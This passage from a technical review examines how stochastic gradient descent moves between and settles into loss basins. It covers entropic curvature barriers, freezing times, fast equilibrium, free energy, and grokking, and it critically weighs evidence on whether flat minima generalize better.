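Symmetry also complicates counting basins. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so every minimum has a huge number of copies. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these swaps explain the barriers between trained networks. Ainsworth and colleagues largely confirmed this by reordering the units of one network to match another, after which the loss barely rose along the straight line between them. Since the copies all make the same predictions, only the total time SGD spends near them matters for generalization, not how it divides that time among them.

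### Rising curvature as a barrier

If a path of exactly constant loss joins two minima, the theorems on exponential shares treat both as one critical component with one energy. The time SGD spends along the path then depends on smaller factors, mainly the curvature. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) measured this curvature in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers (Wide ResNet-16-4) on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and searched for low-loss paths between them. The search places points on the straight line between two networks, links them as if by springs, and moves them at right angles to the path to lower the loss, adding points wherever the loss is still high.

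The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends. But the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian both rose sharply in the interior and fell only close to the two trained networks.

The two-variable loss f = g(y)x²/2 is zero everywhere on the line x = 0, and g(y) is its curvature in the steep x direction. Under constant noise with temperature D, x fluctuates with variance D/g(y), so the slope in the y direction, g′(y)x²/2, averages (D/2) g′(y)/g(y). SGD therefore drifts along the line towards lower curvature, as if the loss were (D/2) log g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic force because it comes only from the fluctuations. Their formula, D log g(y), is twice as large because they lost a factor of 1/2 in the derivative. The corrected version gives a density proportional to 1/√g(y), which agrees with Laplace's method for a curve of minima.

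A further experiment measured the force in a trained network by moving the network back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 ordinary SGD steps. With batch size 16 and step size 0.02, networks that started inside the path drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss increased along the way. Smaller batches and larger steps made them return faster. Without the correction, SGD left the path in other directions, so the experiment measures a force along one path and does not rule out SGD reaching the other minimum by a different route. The path search may also favor certain kinds of path, although straight lines between closely related networks showed the same rise in curvature.

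With this kind of barrier, under constant noise, if the curvature in the middle of the path is c times higher in n directions, the density there is lower by a factor of c^(n/2), whatever the value of D. Doubling the curvature in 50 directions lowers the density by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Because the factor does not depend on D, the crossing time grows only as a power of 1/η, not exponentially as it does for a loss barrier. In a network with many steep directions, it may still be far longer than any training run.

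### SGD moves early and then freezes

To find out when SGD stops changing valleys, Yang and colleagues trained a network with batch size 50 and step size 0.05, and at chosen times ran full-batch gradient descent from a copy of the current weights. Gradient descent has no minibatch noise, so it descends into whichever valley SGD occupies at that moment. They measured the flatness of each endpoint as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

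Continuations from early in the run ended at sharper minima with a higher test loss. Later ones ended at flatter minima with a lower test loss, until a point after which the endpoints hardly changed. Yang and colleagues located that point by comparing which test images the endpoints misclassified. For each pair of endpoints, they divided the number of images that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. They defined the freezing time as the earliest time after which this ratio stayed high for every pair. In most settings SGD froze no later than the step at which it first classified the whole training set correctly.

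The experiment was repeated 20 times for each combination of step size η, from 0.002 to 0.1, and batch size B, from 10 to 500. Stronger noise (larger η/B) delayed freezing in flow time, spread the endpoints more widely, and made them flatter on average. Test accuracy varied little in this small task, so the runs are better evidence about flatness than about generalization.

These results show that SGD changes valleys, but not that it escapes from metastable basins. Early in training, the loss is still high and SGD has not settled anywhere, so it can cross the boundary between two basins on the way down without a long wait or an unlikely climb in loss.

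Other experiments also indicate that training commits to a low-loss region early. Frankle and colleagues trained one network for k epochs, copied it, and finished training the copies with different data orders. When k exceeded a small fraction of the training length, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the finished copies. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-20 and still found a bump in curvature between the copies at values of k large enough to remove the loss barrier.

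### How freezing changes the selection rule

Yang and colleagues explain their results with a loss in two variables, x and y. The variable y measures progress in training, and moving along x leads from a flat valley to a sharp one with equally high walls. As y grows, both valleys become flatter and wider, and the walls between them rise. Because the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, how hard it is to leave a parabolic valley depends only on its width, and here the flat valley is wider.

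Let w₁ be the distance from the minimum to the barrier in the flat valley, w₂ the distance in the sharp valley, and r = (w₁/w₂)². If the landscape stood still, the exit times would contain the factors exp(a) for the sharp valley and exp(ra) for the flat one, where a is proportional to w₂²B/η. The long-run odds of the flat valley against the sharp one would be about

√r exp((r − 1)a).

Stronger noise lowers a, so it makes the preference for the flat valley weaker. In the network experiments stronger noise led to flatter minima.

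The model removes this contradiction because the valleys keep widening. Crossings stop when the exit time from the sharp valley exceeds the time in which the landscape changes appreciably. This happens at some value a = log M, which gives the final odds

√r M^(r−1).

M depends mostly on how fast training changes the landscape, and it grows as the square root of the noise strength. With stronger noise, freezing happens later, at a wider pair of valleys, where the odds are slightly higher.

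For r = 1.5 and M = 100, SGD ends up in the flat valley with probability of about 92%. Quadrupling the noise doubles M and raises this probability to about 95%. If the valleys had stayed as they were at the first freezing point, the same increase in noise would have lowered the flat valley's long-run share to about 70%.

As in training with a decreasing step size, the outcome in the model reflects the shares at the moment crossing stopped. Here, however, the step size is constant, and the noise weakens because the loss becomes flatter. The final probability is therefore a long-run share for an earlier landscape. In 2,000 simulations of the model per setting, later freezing went with a higher chance of ending in the flat valley, as in the network. Yang and colleagues also report results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but the detailed measurements come from the MNIST network.

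### Equilibrium inside the starting basin

SGD may still reach an equilibrium within one basin. Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, study networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. They model such a network by a loss that depends only on the direction of the weight vector x. If the stochastic gradient has size σ/‖x‖, SGD noise increases the squared length of x by η²σ²/‖x‖² per step, and weight decay with strength λ reduces it by 2ηλ‖x‖². These balance when ‖x‖⁴ = ησ²/(2λ), and the direction of x then moves with an effective step size of η/‖x‖² = √(2ηλ)/σ.

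In the usual theory, the distribution reaches its global equilibrium only after a time exponential in 1/√(ηλ). In experiments, however, the outputs of such networks appeared to stabilize after about 1/(ηλ) steps, and an earlier paper turned this observation into the fast equilibrium conjecture. Li and colleagues explain the difference. For almost every starting point, the distribution settles on the minima at the bottom of the starting basin after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and stays there for an exponentially long time. Each basin has its own equilibrium, so the one SGD reaches depends on where it starts.

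The first test used a network with 1,786 parameters, trained on 1,280 MNIST images with η = λ = 1/32. SGD was run 15 times from each of two starting points for 800,000 steps, about 780 times 1/(ηλ). The spread of the runs within each group levelled off at a similar value, while the distance between the groups levelled off at a much larger one. Another test, with a slightly larger network on CIFAR-10 images, lasted 1.28 million steps. The large distance shows that runs from one start did not spread over the whole set of minima, but the two groups could still be in reordered copies of the same basin, which would also be far apart.

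The theorem also describes the diffusion approximation of SGD over exponentially long times, and the approximation is not guaranteed in general to stay accurate for that long. The theorem assumes that the minima form smooth surfaces and that the noise can push the weights in every direction along them.

### Free energy at a fixed step size

The loss of a network trained with a fixed step size often levels off, at a higher value for larger steps. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, compare this to a physical system at fixed temperature T, which minimizes its free energy

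F = U − TS.

For SGD, U is the average training loss, and S is the entropy of the distribution of the weights, which measures how widely they spread. The temperature is inferred from how loss and entropy change together as the step size varies, T = dU/dS, rather than set as an input. For a diffusion with Gaussian noise at temperature D in a quadratic well with d directions, the average loss above the minimum is d·D/2 and the entropy is (d/2) log D plus a constant. Dividing the change in loss by the change in entropy gives T = D.

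In one experiment, two convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with batch size 128 for 1.6 million steps, with the length of the weight vector fixed so that the effective step size stayed constant. One network had 8 channels, too few to fit the training set, and the other had 64. The entropy was estimated from the distances between neighbouring points in windows of 1,000 points from a training run.

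For the small network, loss and entropy levelled off at values that increased with the step size η, and the estimated temperature T was positive and rose smoothly with η. The large network behaved the same way for step sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. At smaller step sizes, its loss and entropy kept falling and T decayed towards zero, so SGD converged towards a minimum.

The difference comes from the noise at the minimum, which vanishes only if the network fits every example. The large network may not quite do so. The size of its minibatch gradients fell roughly as the 0.78th power of the size of the full gradient, whereas the power should be 1 if the network can fit every example exactly. Training on fewer examples brought the power closer to 1.

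The free-energy description is a weak test of the theory of long-run shares. It requires only that the average loss rise with entropy at an increasing rate, and many distributions besides exp(−f/T) meet that condition. The entropy is also estimated from windows of a single run, so it describes how SGD spreads around its current region, not how it divides its time among basins. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that their entropy estimate may be biased in so many dimensions, and that they varied only the step size.

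### Grokking as escape from a metastable state

Some networks fit their training data early but generalize only after a long plateau. This behavior, known as grokking, first appeared in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. It looks like the exit from a metastable basin, which is the explanation Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*.

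One test of the idea uses a linear network with three layers and 170 parameters, whose task has one strong feature and one slightly weaker one. Weight decay of strength β creates separate states, in which the network has learned neither feature, one of them or both. Above β = 0.36 the state with both features disappears, and above 0.42 the network learns nothing. Training at a higher β put networks in the states with one feature or none, and training then continued at β = 0.32 with step size 0.08 and batch size 64. With 512 training examples, one epoch is eight steps.

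| Starting point | Time until the network learned both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 10 epochs |
| One feature learned | about 5,500 epochs |
| No feature learned | more than 10,000 epochs, with a stop at one feature |

In a second experiment, training started from the state with one feature, and the step size η ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 runs for each value. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in B/η (R² = 0.991), as Kramers' law predicts.

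In these runs the training and test errors fell together, unlike in grokking. With only 25 training examples and β = 0.0025, however, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and dropped when the network learned the second feature.

The delays are real, but several details do not fit the claim that noise carried the network over a loss barrier:

- The slope of the fitted line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the calculated one of 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space. But under Kramers' law those directions affect the prefactor, which shifts the line without changing its slope.
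- For β = 0.32 and a feature of strength 0.8, the loss formula in their appendix gives a loss of about 0.340 with the weaker feature and 0.320 without it. The state with both features is then the metastable one, and noise should not favor it.
- In a network with all weights at zero, the gradient of every example is zero, because each layer's gradient contains the product of the other layers' weights. Minibatch noise cannot move SGD out of that state at all. In a network that has fully settled into the one-feature state, a similar argument shows that SGD cannot add the second feature. An earlier paper by Wang and Jacot on such networks accordingly describes "one-way jumps from high to low rank".
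- The stated batch size of 64 exceeds the 25 examples of the sparse experiment. Unless the batches repeat examples, each step uses the full gradient and has no noise.

The escapes may therefore have started from small remnants of the missing feature in the prepared weights. The result is even harder to extend to other networks. For nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner cite the same sudden changes as β varies but do not report escape times.

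Measurements on a nonlinear network suggest that it did not move between basins in a single jump. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic and estimated the volume of low loss around its weights. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed and the test accuracy rose sharply. The volume shrank steadily over this period, even while the accuracy was still flat. If the network had waited in one basin and then jumped to a larger one, the volume would have stayed constant and then suddenly increased.

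### Are the favored minima flat?

Whether SGD spends the most time in flat basins depends on the noise. Constant Gaussian noise favors the minimum with the lowest loss, whereas noise that grows with loss and curvature can favor a flat minimum with a higher loss.

SGD can also end at flat minima without favoring some basins over others. During full-batch gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a network typically grows until it reaches the stability limit, 2/η. With minibatches it usually levels off at a lower value, so the noise produces flatter solutions during descent. Yang and colleagues argue that the valleys they studied were all stable, so the preference for flat ones needs another explanation. Selection between basins and flattening during descent both occur in most experiments, and a flat endpoint alone is not enough to tell which one produced it.

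### The reparameterization objection

Flatness can change while the function stays the same. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 for networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive signals unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by it leaves every output unchanged. For example, suppose a network predicts a₂·max(a₁x, 0) and exactly fits the single point x = 1, y = 1 under the loss ½(prediction − y)². The trace of the Hessian is then a₁² + a₂², which is 2 for a₁ = a₂ = 1 and about 100 for a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 0.1, although the predictions are identical.

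Sharpness can be measured in a way that rescaling the weights does not affect. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Jang and colleagues built such a measure from the Fisher information and used it to improve training. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another, based on how unevenly the curvature is spread over the Hessian's eigenvalues, and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. Another approach is to consider sharpness together with the norm of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a model's test error in terms of how much random change its weights tolerate. Rescaling that lowers the sharpness often raises the norm, so the two together are a more robust measure than sharpness alone.

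These replies leave a gap in the five-step argument. The invariant measures may predict generalization well, but the theory does not show that SGD favors minima that are flat by those measures. SGD responds to the ordinary Hessian, as Di Carlo and colleagues point out, so the long-run share of time it spends near each minimum depends on how the network is parametrized. Weight decay narrows the gap in practice. In the example above, it penalizes a₁² + a₂² and pushes the two weights towards equal size, where the ordinary trace is lowest.

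### Does flatness predict generalization?

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested the connection on many trained image classifiers. For pairs of models in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, they counted how often that model had the larger gap between test and training loss. A rate near 50% would mean the two measures carry no information, and 0% would mean perfect agreement. All their sharpness measures scale each weight's perturbation by the weight's size, which removes the effect of rescaling.

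Measures of flatness close to the minimum often failed. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, with the length of the weight vector as the complexity measure, the Hessian trace had a failure rate of 49.5%. When Cheng and colleagues instead averaged the rise in loss under random changes of about half the size of each weight, the rate fell to 3.4%. For VGG13 without batch normalization, it fell from 61.0% to 3.0%. With changes this large, the average rise in loss measures something closer to the width of the low-loss region than to the curvature at its bottom.

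The complexity measure matters at least as much. Cheng and colleagues also measured complexity by the norm of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which stays the same when different weights represent the same function. With this measure, the Hessian trace gave a rate of 4.1% for the same ResNet18 models, which means that much of the explanation comes from the outputs rather than from sharpness. In a pool of four architectures, the large-perturbation measure gave 2.1% with the output norm and 29.9% with the weight norm. One architecture, WideResNet without batch normalization, remained unexplained, with a rate of about 31% even under the measures that worked best elsewhere.

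Flat minima do not always generalize better than sharp ones. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, for convex losses, a flat minimum of the training loss can have a high expected loss on new data while a sharp one is optimal. It also shows that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks low loss across a whole neighbourhood of the weights, can converge to a sharp minimum that generalizes poorly. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that any generalization bound covering all minima with a Hessian trace up to some limit becomes meaningless once that limit is large enough.

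*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found in large-scale experiments that weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often led to sharper minima, which could also generalize better. The paper suggests that some functions need more curvature. In its synthetic classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes increased sharpness even in models that generalized perfectly.

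Fan and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the evidence by separating two kinds of comparison. They measured how far the weights can move in random directions before the training loss exceeds a threshold, and converted these distances into a volume. On the loss for a small part of MNIST, minima from training on the whole dataset had much smaller volumes than minima from training on that part alone. Yet the minima from the whole dataset generalized far better, with a test accuracy of 97.7% against 67.5% for training on 0.1% of the data, so flatness does not identify the best solution.

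Among minima found with the same data, larger volumes went with better generalization, as usual. SAM and smaller batches found larger volumes and gave somewhat better accuracy, while minima fitted to extra examples with wrong labels had smaller volumes and generalized badly. Comparisons with the same data are the relevant ones for SGD, which only sees the loss for its own training set. The gains in flatness and accuracy from clipped heavy-tailed noise also come from comparisons of this kind. Within one loss, a preference for large basins therefore helps SGD avoid bad solutions, but it also steers SGD away from the sharp ones that would generalize best.
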